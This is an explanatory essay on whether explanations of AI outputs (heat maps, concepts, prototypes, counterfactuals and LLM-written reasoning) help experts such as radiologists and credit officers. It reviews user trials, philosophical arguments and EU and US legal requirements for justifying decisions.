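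A trial that records only the final diagnosis could also miss a benefit. Sümer and colleagues point out that their geneticists had to choose an answer even when the explanation left them unconvinced, whereas in a clinic they would have looked for more information about the patient. A map that makes a doctor less sure of a wrong answer might lead her to order a genetic test that would settle the diagnosis. To detect this, researchers would have to let participants request another test, then count how often they did so when one was needed and how many unnecessary tests the map prompted.

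### Whether the expert can check the answer

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps people make better decisions when it lets them check the model's answer with less work than finding the answer themselves. This would account for most of the results. A surgeon can easily see a glioma on an MRI scan, but grading it is difficult. A map that highlights the tumour shows her what she has already found and doesn't help her grade it. Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own maps, which lacked any reasons, context or description of clinical features that could help a surgeon recognise a wrong prediction.

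By the same account, a heat map should help in tasks where the evidence is hard to find but easy to judge. A radiologist may need several minutes to search a chest CT scan for small nodules, but only seconds to judge a spot that someone points out to her. A heat map spares her the search, provided it marks the right place.

A heat map makes only false alarms easy for a radiologist to catch. If the network reports a nodule and the map marks a blood vessel, she can see at once that the alarm is false. If the network reports nothing, the map gives her nothing to check, and she has to search the whole scan to find out whether the network missed something. The explanation would therefore do little to protect against missed cancers, though the prediction itself might still help.

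Trials have not yet confirmed that heat maps help more with searching than with judging. The lung CT study is consistent with this idea but cannot isolate the map's effect. The prostate and X-ray studies also involved searching, and their maps did not help, though the prostate maps were badly placed and the X-ray network was wrong almost half the time. A three-condition trial of a search task, using a network that locates its findings well, is still missing.

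All of these participants worked in health care, and checking may take more or less effort for fraud analysts and credit officers. Suppose the top attributions for a flagged payment are the time since the last payment and the distance from it. The analyst looks at those two fields and sees that someone used the card in two distant cities within ten minutes, which nearly settles the case. If the top attribution is the merchant's country, she still has to find out whether the customer was travelling, which is the question she started with. The same SHAP display could therefore help with some alerts but not others.

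One objection to this account is that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. A map that highlights the hospital's marker does not show whether the patient has pneumonia, but it gives the radiologist a good reason to ignore the score and rely on her own reading. This works only if the map is faithful and she treats it as evidence about the network. Maps may also contain a warning that people don't notice. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the maps for right and wrong predictions differed in a measure of how spread out they were. Software could turn such a measure into an alert, so the expert would not need to interpret the colours.

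A second objection is that an easy check doesn't help if the expert doesn't make it. The eye-tracking results and the surgeons' lack of interest in the maps suggest that inattention may limit the benefit as much as the content of the explanation does. Yet when Jin and colleagues asked the surgeons when they would want an explanation, 16 of them chose "to verify AI's decisions", one of the most popular answers. They may have asked for so few maps because they had learned that these maps could not help them do so. A trial could separate the effect of inattention from that of unhelpful maps by making participants look at the map before they answer.

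The account also risks becoming circular if researchers decide whether an explanation allowed a quick check only after they know whether it helped. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, they would first have to time how long experts take to confirm or reject an answer with and without the map, and then test whether the maps that save the most time prevent the most mistakes.

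## Explanations by concept, similar case, counterfactual and written reasoning

A heat map marks a place on a film, but a radiologist checking a pneumonia score usually also needs to know what the network found there and why it counts towards pneumonia. Four other kinds of explanation are meant to provide this information. The table shows what each might look like for the film with a cloudy patch in the right lung and a score of 0.9.

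| Explanation | What the radiologist might see | How the software produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | "Cloudy patch: 0.9. Air-filled airways visible inside it: 0.9." | Estimates a value for each named finding |
| Similar cases | Three earlier films of patients with confirmed pneumonia | Finds the films with the most similar values inside the network |
| Counterfactual | The same film with a clear right lung and a score of 0.2 | Generates a similar film that gets a different result |
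| Written reasoning | "The lower right lung is cloudy but the heart's border is sharp, which suggests pneumonia in the lower lobe." | A language model that accepts images writes the text |

### Concepts

A concept is a finding that experts already have a name for. A concept bottleneck network has two parts. The first, g, estimates the concept values c from the image x, and the second, h, computes the score from those values alone:

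S = h(c), with c = g(x)

Suppose h computes the score as 0.6 × (cloudy patch) + 0.4 × (visible airways). If both values are 0.9, the score is 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9. A radiologist who sees no airways can set the airways value to 0, which lowers the score to 0.54.

Developers can also look for concepts in a trained network that has no bottleneck. In TCAV, they collect images with and without the concept, record one layer's values for each image, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. They then compute the slope of the score in that direction. If the score's slopes for two units are 0.5 and −0.25 and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the result is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so more of the concept would raise the score. Like any slope, this result is 0 when the score is saturated. The direction can also represent something other than the concept, and if all the example films with cloudy patches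 came from one hospital, it may represent that hospital's scanner.

*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) describes a network, developed with scans of 1,224 men, that explains its diagnoses using features from PI-RADS, the scheme radiologists use to grade prostate lesions from 1 to 5. Experts confirmed 80% of its visual and written explanations (1,080 of 1,352). For lesions of grade 3, which are ambiguous, non-experts' confidence was 4.1 on a five-point scale with the system and 3.4 without it, and they read 58 seconds faster when they used it.

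The 80% figure means that the explanations usually fitted the scan. It doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on the named features, because a network can compute the two independently. Diagnostic Imaging quotes the researchers' hope that the features will help readers spot obvious misclassifications. Gains in confidence and speed can't confirm this, since readers who accepted the network's answer without checking it would also be faster and more confident.

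Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, tested a concept bottleneck on the ultrasound pictures used to estimate a fetus's weight. These pictures must show the head, abdomen or thigh bone in a standard view. The first stage of the network outlines the anatomy. The second rates properties such as symmetry, magnification and whether the ends of the bone are visible. The third uses those ratings to decide which body part the picture shows and whether the view is standard. If the network rates a picture of the head as not symmetrical, the sonographer knows what to correct.

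The network's overall accuracy was 96.3%, but 6,010 of the 9,352 images came from a background class that it recognised perfectly. If the test set had the same mix, accuracy on the remaining images was about 90%. Two experts agreed with 74.2% of the concept explanations for 120 images. Forty-six clinicians from six hospitals rated the explanations for 12 images and found them useful in 75.0% of cases. Trainees, who presumably need the feedback most, found them useful least often (66.7%), and experts most often (80.1%).

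Bashir and colleagues did not test whether the feedback led to better scans or outcomes, and their clinicians could not change a concept value to see how the result changed. Even so, they evaluated their explanations more fully than most studies do. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* found that only 17 of 387 studies reported any evaluation of their explanations beyond displaying them.

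A bottleneck makes the score depend only on the concept values, but those values can carry hidden information. Suppose the network gives "cloudy patch" a value of 0.9 when the hospital's marker is on the film and 0.6 when it isn't, and the final stage computes 3 × (cloudy patch) − 1.8. The score is 0.9 with the marker and 0 without it. A display that lists every concept above 0.5 as present would show the same explanation for both films.

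Rounding the values to 0 or 1 before the final stage would prevent this, but would also discard legitimate information, such as how dense the patch is. Developers can check for hidden information by training one final stage on the network's estimates and another on radiologists' own yes-or-no labels. If the first is more accurate on new films, the estimates contain information that the labels don't. Neither step helps if the network reports a cloudy patch only because it detected the marker. To find that out, developers have to edit the marker and see whether the concept value changes.

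### Similar cases and prototypes

Software finds similar cases by treating the values in a late layer of the network as coordinates and finding the archived films nearest to the new one. If the new film is at (3, 1), an archived film at (2.8, 1.2) is 0.28 away and one at (1, 3) is 2.83 away, so the software shows the first. This is a post hoc explanation, because the network computed its score without using the archive.

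A prototype network learns a set of typical examples, or parts of examples, during training and makes its prediction by comparing a new image with them. The score is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to these prototypes. If an X-ray has a similarity of 0.9 to a pneumonia prototype with a weight of 1.2, and 0.3 to a healthy prototype with a weight of −0.6, its score is 1.08 − 0.18 = 0.9.

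In both cases, the network may measure similarity by different features than the expert would use. If the first coordinate responds to the hospital's marker, the nearest film may be the nearest because it has the same marker. A radiologist who sees a cloudy patch in both films would assume that the patches made them similar. The prototype network's similarities do determine its score, but the pictures alone don't show what makes two images similar. A developer can test whether the marker is responsible by removing it and repeating the comparison.

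In a small trial, prototype explanations gave clinicians little benefit beyond a network's prediction. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the network's prediction, and finally with prototype explanations as well. Each clinician judged 65 images at every stage.

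| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the prediction | 15.7 days |
| With the prediction and the explanation | 14.3 days |

The prediction reduced the error by 7.8 days, and the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test designed for separate groups, although the same ten people took part in every stage, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The result still resembles those of the heat map trials, in which most of the improvement came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful because several studies in their review associate concepts and example cases with better decisions, though the link is less clear for attributions.

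### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to differ for the network to give another answer. In its simplest form, the software looks for the altered input x′ that solves

minimise D(x, x′) subject to S(x′) < 0.5

where D measures how far x′ is from the original x. On the film with two findings, removing either finding leaves the score at 1. The score falls below 0.5 only if x1 + x2 does, and the smallest change that achieves this fades both findings to just under 0.25. The counterfactual therefore reveals that both findings have to fade, which gradients and occlusion missed.

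The smallest change to a real image that alters a classifier's answer is often an imperceptible change to many pixels, like the one that can make a classifier label a cat an "airliner". *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The system learns to turn chest X-rays with pneumonia into healthy-looking ones and the reverse. Training rewards it for producing realistic X-rays, recovering the original when it translates an X-ray back, and changing the classifier's answer.

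In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, participants who saw counterfactual images understood the classifier better, and were more satisfied and more trusting, than those who saw explanations from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. This makes sense because a layperson can see that a lung has become clearer without knowing what a highlighted region contains. A radiologist may gain less because she already knows what pneumonia looks like.

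A generated film has the advantage that anyone can run the classifier on it and confirm that the score has changed. But the generator may have changed more than it needed to. It learns from films with and without pneumonia, and if most of the pneumonia films have the hospital's marker, a realistic healthy film will lack it. The developer can check by restoring each altered area separately. Suppose the score fell from 0.9 to 0.2 when the generator removed both the cloudy patch and the marker. If restoring the marker returns the score to 0.9, while restoring the patch leaves it at 0.2, the classifier relies on the marker, and the clearing of the lung that the radiologist noticed did not lower the score.

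Counterfactuals also have to be realistic and clinically relevant. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods for medical images, describes generating such counterfactuals as a complex task. If a counterfactual X-ray removes the pneumonia but also makes the heart slightly smaller, a radiologist could think that heart size affected the score.

### Written reasoning

A multimodal language model can write a diagnosis and the reasons for it in the terms a colleague would use. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test with radiologists, in which 101 Americans assessed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group of 24 had no AI. The others received advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three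 formats. One of these, the stepwise format, described the reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

| | One diagnosis, little or no explanation | Five ranked diagnoses | Stepwise reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the model's advice | 75% | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
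| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Only the gain from stepwise reasoning was statistically significant. Stepwise reasoning was also 7.2 points better than the bare diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Participants rated the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the difference.

Part of that advantage came from better advice. Asking for stepwise reasoning raised the number of cases the model got right from 15 to 16 out of 20. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the extra correct case could explain up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with stepwise reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 89.6% with a single diagnosis alone, and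 stepwise reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice could make the most difference. Stepwise reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with stepwise reasoning as with almost no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was correct and in 94.0% if it was incorrect, which suggests that they were not checking the reasoning carefully. The ranked list did lead to much more over-reliance than the stepwise text. But the benefit of the stepwise text over a bare diagnosis seems to come mostly from better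 advice and from radiologists accepting right answers more readily. That was enough to raise accuracy, because the model alone did better than any group of radiologists.

In an August 2026 study in *Radiology*, higher-quality written rationales for chest images made readers both less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept wrong ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Expertise gave readers some protection. When experts described the images in words, the model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76%. Its main weakness was therefore in reading the images, which fluent reasoning can easily hide.

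Written reasoning may also be unfaithful, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. The model writes its reasons before the diagnosis, so the diagnosis can depend on them, but it can also depend on parts of the image that the text doesn't mention. One test is to change "the lower right lung is cloudy" to "both lungs are clear" and let the model continue. If it still diagnoses pneumonia, the diagnosis didn't depend on the original sentence. A second test is to remove the hospital's marker from the image. If the diagnosis changes and neither version of the text mentions the marker, the text has left out a real reason. A radiologist who reads only the finished text can't detect either fault, because the medical reasoning in it may be sound.

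### When a heat map is the better choice

Heat maps are still better for finding cues that nobody has named. A heat map can highlight a marker in the corner of an image, but a concept bottleneck uses concepts that its developers chose in advance, and a list of lung findings would not include the marker.

Attribution methods also take less work to apply to a network already in use. Bashir and colleagues labelled 3,342 images by hand to build their concept bottleneck, and a counterfactual generator must be trained separately. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass through the existing network. For some tasks, such as searching a CT scan for nodules, knowing where to look may also be enough.

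It is often best to combine a heat map with one of the other explanations. AuntMinnie's *Explainable artificial intelligence elevates prostate MRI reads* describes an early version of Hamm's system that lists PI-RADS features and draws a colour map over the scan to show the radiologist where to look for them. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations, heat maps and both together in a large experiment where the AI and its explanations were sometimes wrong. Written explanations alone led to over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. If the text describes a cloudy patch in the right lung but the map highlights the left, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the answer.

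## Using an explanation to justify a decision

An expert who acts on a network's output may later have to defend the decision to a patient, a refused borrower, an auditor or a court. An explanation identifies what produced the output, while a justification gives reasons for the decision that other people can assess. If a network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9 because of the hospital's marker on the image, the marker completely explains the score but does not justify treating the patient. A decision can also be justified without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, and they could justify this by pointing to patients' results.

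### What a heat map adds to a biopsy recommendation

Suppose a network flags a nodule on a CT scan of the lungs, and a Grad-CAM map marks the nodule. The radiologist has to decide whether to recommend a biopsy, which can injure the lung. She estimates a 20% probability of cancer from the nodule's size, edge and growth. In tests on similar nodules, the network flagged 90% of the cancers and 20% of the benign ones.

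Of 1,000 such nodules, 200 would be cancers and 800 benign. The network would flag 180 of the cancers and 160 of the benign nodules, so 53% of the flagged nodules would be cancers. A colleague can check this reasoning, which does not use the heat map.

The map changes the probability only if maps for correct alerts differ from maps for false ones.

| How often the map marks the nodule | Cancers flagged and marked | Benign nodules flagged and marked | Probability of cancer |
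|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct alerts, 90% of false alerts | 162 | 144 | 53% |
| 90% of correct alerts, 45% of false alerts | 162 | 72 | 69% |

In the first row, the radiologist learns nothing from seeing the nodule marked. In the second, the mark is evidence of cancer, and a map that marked something else would lower the probability of cancer to 17%. Nobody can determine these rates from a single map, but a vendor could measure them.

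The map may still help her find the nodule. It may also give her a reason to distrust the alert, for instance if the map marks a surgical clip and someone confirms that the clip affects the score. Neither use supports a diagnosis of cancer.

### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients. They say current methods fail in too many ways to deliver, for an individual patient, the benefits that advocates hope for: earning clinicians' trust, opening the system's reasoning to inspection and reducing bias. They would instead rely on rigorous validation, which means testing the system on new patients, including patients at other hospitals.

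*Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that a post hoc explanation may do harm. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, the paper calls the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the system better.

Validation gives an error rate for a group of patients, whereas the radiologist has to decide about one. Blood tests have the same limitation, and doctors rely on them. The limitation matters more when the patient differs from those used in validation, for example because she has had part of a lung removed.

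A more serious difficulty is that a network can predict accurately and still be a bad guide to action. If hospitals send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, the extra care may lower their death rate. A network trained on the records would then correctly predict a low risk of death for them and do well in validation. A doctor who used that prediction to decide whom to send home would put these patients in danger. An attribution could point a developer to the problem by giving asthma a negative value. Explanations are therefore useful before and during validation, even if they can't replace it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend the field against its critics, who doubt that the techniques are reliable enough to include in guidelines and standards.

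### Whether reliability is enough

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a network's result without an explanation.

1. No person can follow a deep network's calculation from beginning to end.
2. A heat map comes from a further procedure that the doctor can't follow either, so it only moves the problem from the network to that procedure.
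3. If a process has proved reliable, people have good reason to believe its results, whether or not they can follow it.
4. A doctor can therefore justifiably believe the results of a reliable network.

Durán and Jongsma call this view computational reliabilism. It draws on four kinds of evidence: comparison with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model, the record of earlier uses, and expert judgement. In their example, doctors may trust a system that calculates chemotherapy doses because it usually calculates them correctly.

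The second step seems to prove less than Durán and Jongsma want. If reliability can justify trust in a network that nobody can follow, it can also justify trust in an explanation method that has passed suitable tests. Durán and Jongsma later count transparency among the possible signs of reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note a tension in the original paper, which describes transparency as unnecessary in one place and necessary in another.

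Durán and Jongsma's conclusion covers only whether to believe a system's output, not what to do about it. If a reliable system detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would be putting safety first. A 53% chance of cancer could justify a biopsy for one patient and further scans for another who is frail or does not want a biopsy. The doctor and the patient have to supply the reasons for these choices.

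Véliz and colleagues reply that facts and values are harder to separate when the system recommends treatment. A recommendation for chemotherapy may contain hidden judgements about how much pain is worth a longer life, and the patient can't question them. They also warn that a reliable system can become unreliable. In their example, a system learns that patients from one postcode, near a toxic factory, tend to have severe cancers. If the factory closes, the system may start to overdiagnose severe cancer there. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A claim that a system is reliable should therefore specify the place, the date and the group of patients it applies to.

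Some critics fear that doctors could not be held responsible for results they can't explain. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them. The comparison holds for a doctor's decision to use a result, but a doctor can hardly be held responsible for a fault that the vendor concealed. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes the division of professional and legal responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnoses as not yet fully resolved.

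### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the problem by using models people can read. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

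An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still mislead about how the model works. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial system, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

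Her second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data. For rearrest, a program called CORELS produced a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

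- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype each factor 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. CORELS finds its rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

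With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

For a 19-year-old man with no record, his age and sex are a complete and faithful explanation of the list's prediction. A judge could reasonably decide that these reasons do not justify detaining him. An interpretable model helps the defendant by making the reasons visible, but they may still be bad reasons for the decision.

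Rudin's first premise applies best to surrogate models such as LIME's, and less to gradients, which are exact but easily misread. Her second premise is weaker for images, where she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Using an interpretable network that missed more cancers than an opaque one would harm patients, unless radiologists working with the interpretable network made fewer mistakes overall.

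She offers two policies that allow for this. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker policy would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are. The second seems hard to object to, since it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for the specific task.

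In a passage that Health Exec quotes, *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also accepts some loss of accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness" where fairness matters most. Rudin's argument is more convincing for credit than for CT scans, because lending decisions usually rest on tabular data and applicants have a strong interest in a fair procedure.

### The ethical case for explanations

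In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) accept that validation is necessary but argue that it is not enough. Their medical argument is that even a well-tested system makes mistakes, so when it disagrees with the doctor, she has to decide which of them is wrong. An explanation is a safeguard because it lets her check whether the factors behind the output make clinical sense.

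The premise about checking is empirical, and the trials with radiologists and other experts give it little support in the case of heat maps. Amann and colleagues themselves expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative training data, and less with random errors.

Amann and colleagues also compare AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general how a blood test works but can't explain one patient's result beyond that. The equivalent for an AI system is a list of the inputs that matter overall. Amann and colleagues think this list may be enough for some uses, but that riskier ones also need an explanation of the individual prediction. The distinction is sensible because the general list can be prepared and tested once, before anyone's treatment depends on it.

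They also argue that patient autonomy is at stake. A system may rank treatments by survival when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering, and they argue that she can't give informed consent unless she and her doctor can find out whether the system's goals match hers. An attribution wouldn't reveal this. If the developers trained the network to predict survival, a heat map or a SHAP list would show which features affected that prediction, but the patient would learn about the goal from the system's documentation. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue more generally that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

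Amann and colleagues also reject the excuse that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They think that withholding an explanation when one is possible makes it harder for the doctor to catch mistakes, and they would accept a model on performance alone only where no explanation is possible. A duty to provide an explanation is plausible if the explanation is faithful and helps. If it is unfaithful, it may give the doctor confidence in a wrong answer, and the duty not to harm patients would count against providing it.

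### When the two sides have opposed interests

A hospital and its radiologists usually want the same thing from an explanation, but a bank and an applicant it has refused do not. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this conflict of interest keeps post-hoc explanations from serving their purpose. An applicant can use an explanation to contest a refusal only if the explanation is true. But a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for its output, so the bank has to choose how to explain it, and it has an interest in choosing an explanation the applicant can't challenge.

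The bank can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data, and the exact shape of the model's boundary between approval and refusal. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction for one person in a standard income dataset. One version of SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large share of the attribution, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth feature highest. As the earlier evidence on disagreement between methods suggests, the bank could use the method whose explanation it preferred without falsifying anything.

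Trust between people often survives such conflicts because they deal with each other repeatedly, and a person caught giving false reasons loses credibility. An applicant who receives a single letter doesn't have this protection. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would do better to test the decisions directly.

A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the method, settings and reference data before the bank makes any decisions, but the bank could still choose among models of similar accuracy whose explanations differ. An examiner can more easily check a counterfactual, such as that €10,000 more income would have changed the decision. However, the bank still decides which counterfactual to mention, and may prefer one about income to one about postcode.

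If the patient in the biopsy case suffers a collapsed lung and sues, the hospital has a reason to look for the map that makes the recommendation appear most sensible. A map saved with its settings at the time of the decision is better evidence of what the radiologist saw than one the hospital's lawyers commission two years later.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. As Bordt and colleagues explain, it allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An attribution doesn't satisfy any of these rights, though it may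 help someone to use them. Article 22 would not normally cover the biopsy, because a radiologist recommends it.

Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a loan decision that a credit officer has signed. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

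Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears only in a recital, which is part of the law's introduction. Bordt and colleagues note that recitals are not binding in the same way as the articles.

The Court settled much of the dispute in February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different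 personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

A list of SHAP values probably is not enough by itself, because it does not show how the result would change if the applicant's income were different. To show that, the bank would have to run the model again with a different income. It would also have to describe the procedure, including any rules it applied after the model produced the score.

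The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Bordt and colleagues found that the 2021 draft, which had similar wording, imposed a duty of transparency but arguably no duty to explain each output. A heat map could help a vendor comply with Article 13, but the article does not require one, and a map without error rates would not comply.

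Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and disregard or reverse the output. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account. A vendor who relies on a heat map should test how it affects radiologists' decisions, because a heat map that makes them more willing to accept wrong outputs would work against the article's purpose.

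Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. If a decision based on certain high-risk systems affects people significantly and, in their view, adversely, they can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution explains only the network's score, so the bank would also have to explain how much weight the score had, what else the credit officer considered and why she refused the loan. The right covers uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient who wanted reasons for a biopsy would normally have to rely on medical law.

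*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

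### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before deep learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just state that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

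This is closer to what attributions provide, and the official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose a baseline. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the example below, the lender's score is a simple sum of points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
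|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 35 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| Years in the job | 10 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

The main reason is income with the first baseline and debt with the second. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, so two lenders using the same model could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

A lender that uses a deep network also has to make sure that the factors it lists affected the score. If it used the version of SHAP that can credit a postcode the network ignores, its refusal letter could wrongly give the postcode as a reason.

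The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It noted that post hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, the Bureau warned lenders not to choose the closest reason from its sample list if it doesn't reflect the real one.

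In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### What the expert can record

For the biopsy, the radiologist could record four things.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The output | The system, its version, the nodule it flagged, and a score of 0.8 against an alert threshold of 0.5 |
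| Tested error rates for such cases | Flags 90% of cancers and 20% of benign nodules among nodules of this size with irregular edges; tested at this hospital in the past year |
| Her own findings | A 12 mm nodule with an irregular edge, up from 8 mm six months ago, in a patient who smoked for 30 years; noted before she saw the alert |
| Use of the explanation | The heat map helped her find the nodule; she did not treat it as evidence of cancer |

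*Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as being able to trace each decision to a specific version of the model. The version matters because an update can change the model's error rates.

The error rates have to come from cases like this one. The radiologist's 20% estimate already takes the irregular edge into account, and the network may respond to the same edge, in which case using its general error rate would count the edge twice. If the network flags 60% of benign nodules with irregular edges, rather than the general rate of 20%, it will flag 480 of the 800 benign ones. The probability of cancer after an alert is then 27%, not 53%.

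She should write down her own findings before she sees the alert, so that a later reader can tell which conclusions she reached without it. If the alert changed her mind, she should record that too, along with her reasons for choosing a biopsy over another scan and what the patient wanted.

The last entry should claim no more than the explanation supports. She can write that the map marked the nodule, but writing that the AI found the edge suspicious would be a guess, because the map shows only a location. If she overruled the alert because the map marked a surgical clip, she should note whether anyone had tested how the clip affected the score.

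A credit officer can keep the same kind of record, adding the method and baseline that the bank used to choose its stated reasons. The bank should specify both in its lending policy before it receives the application. If the officer refused the loan because of an unexplained gap in the applicant's employment history, the officer should record that reason and give it to the applicant, even if SHAP ranked income first.
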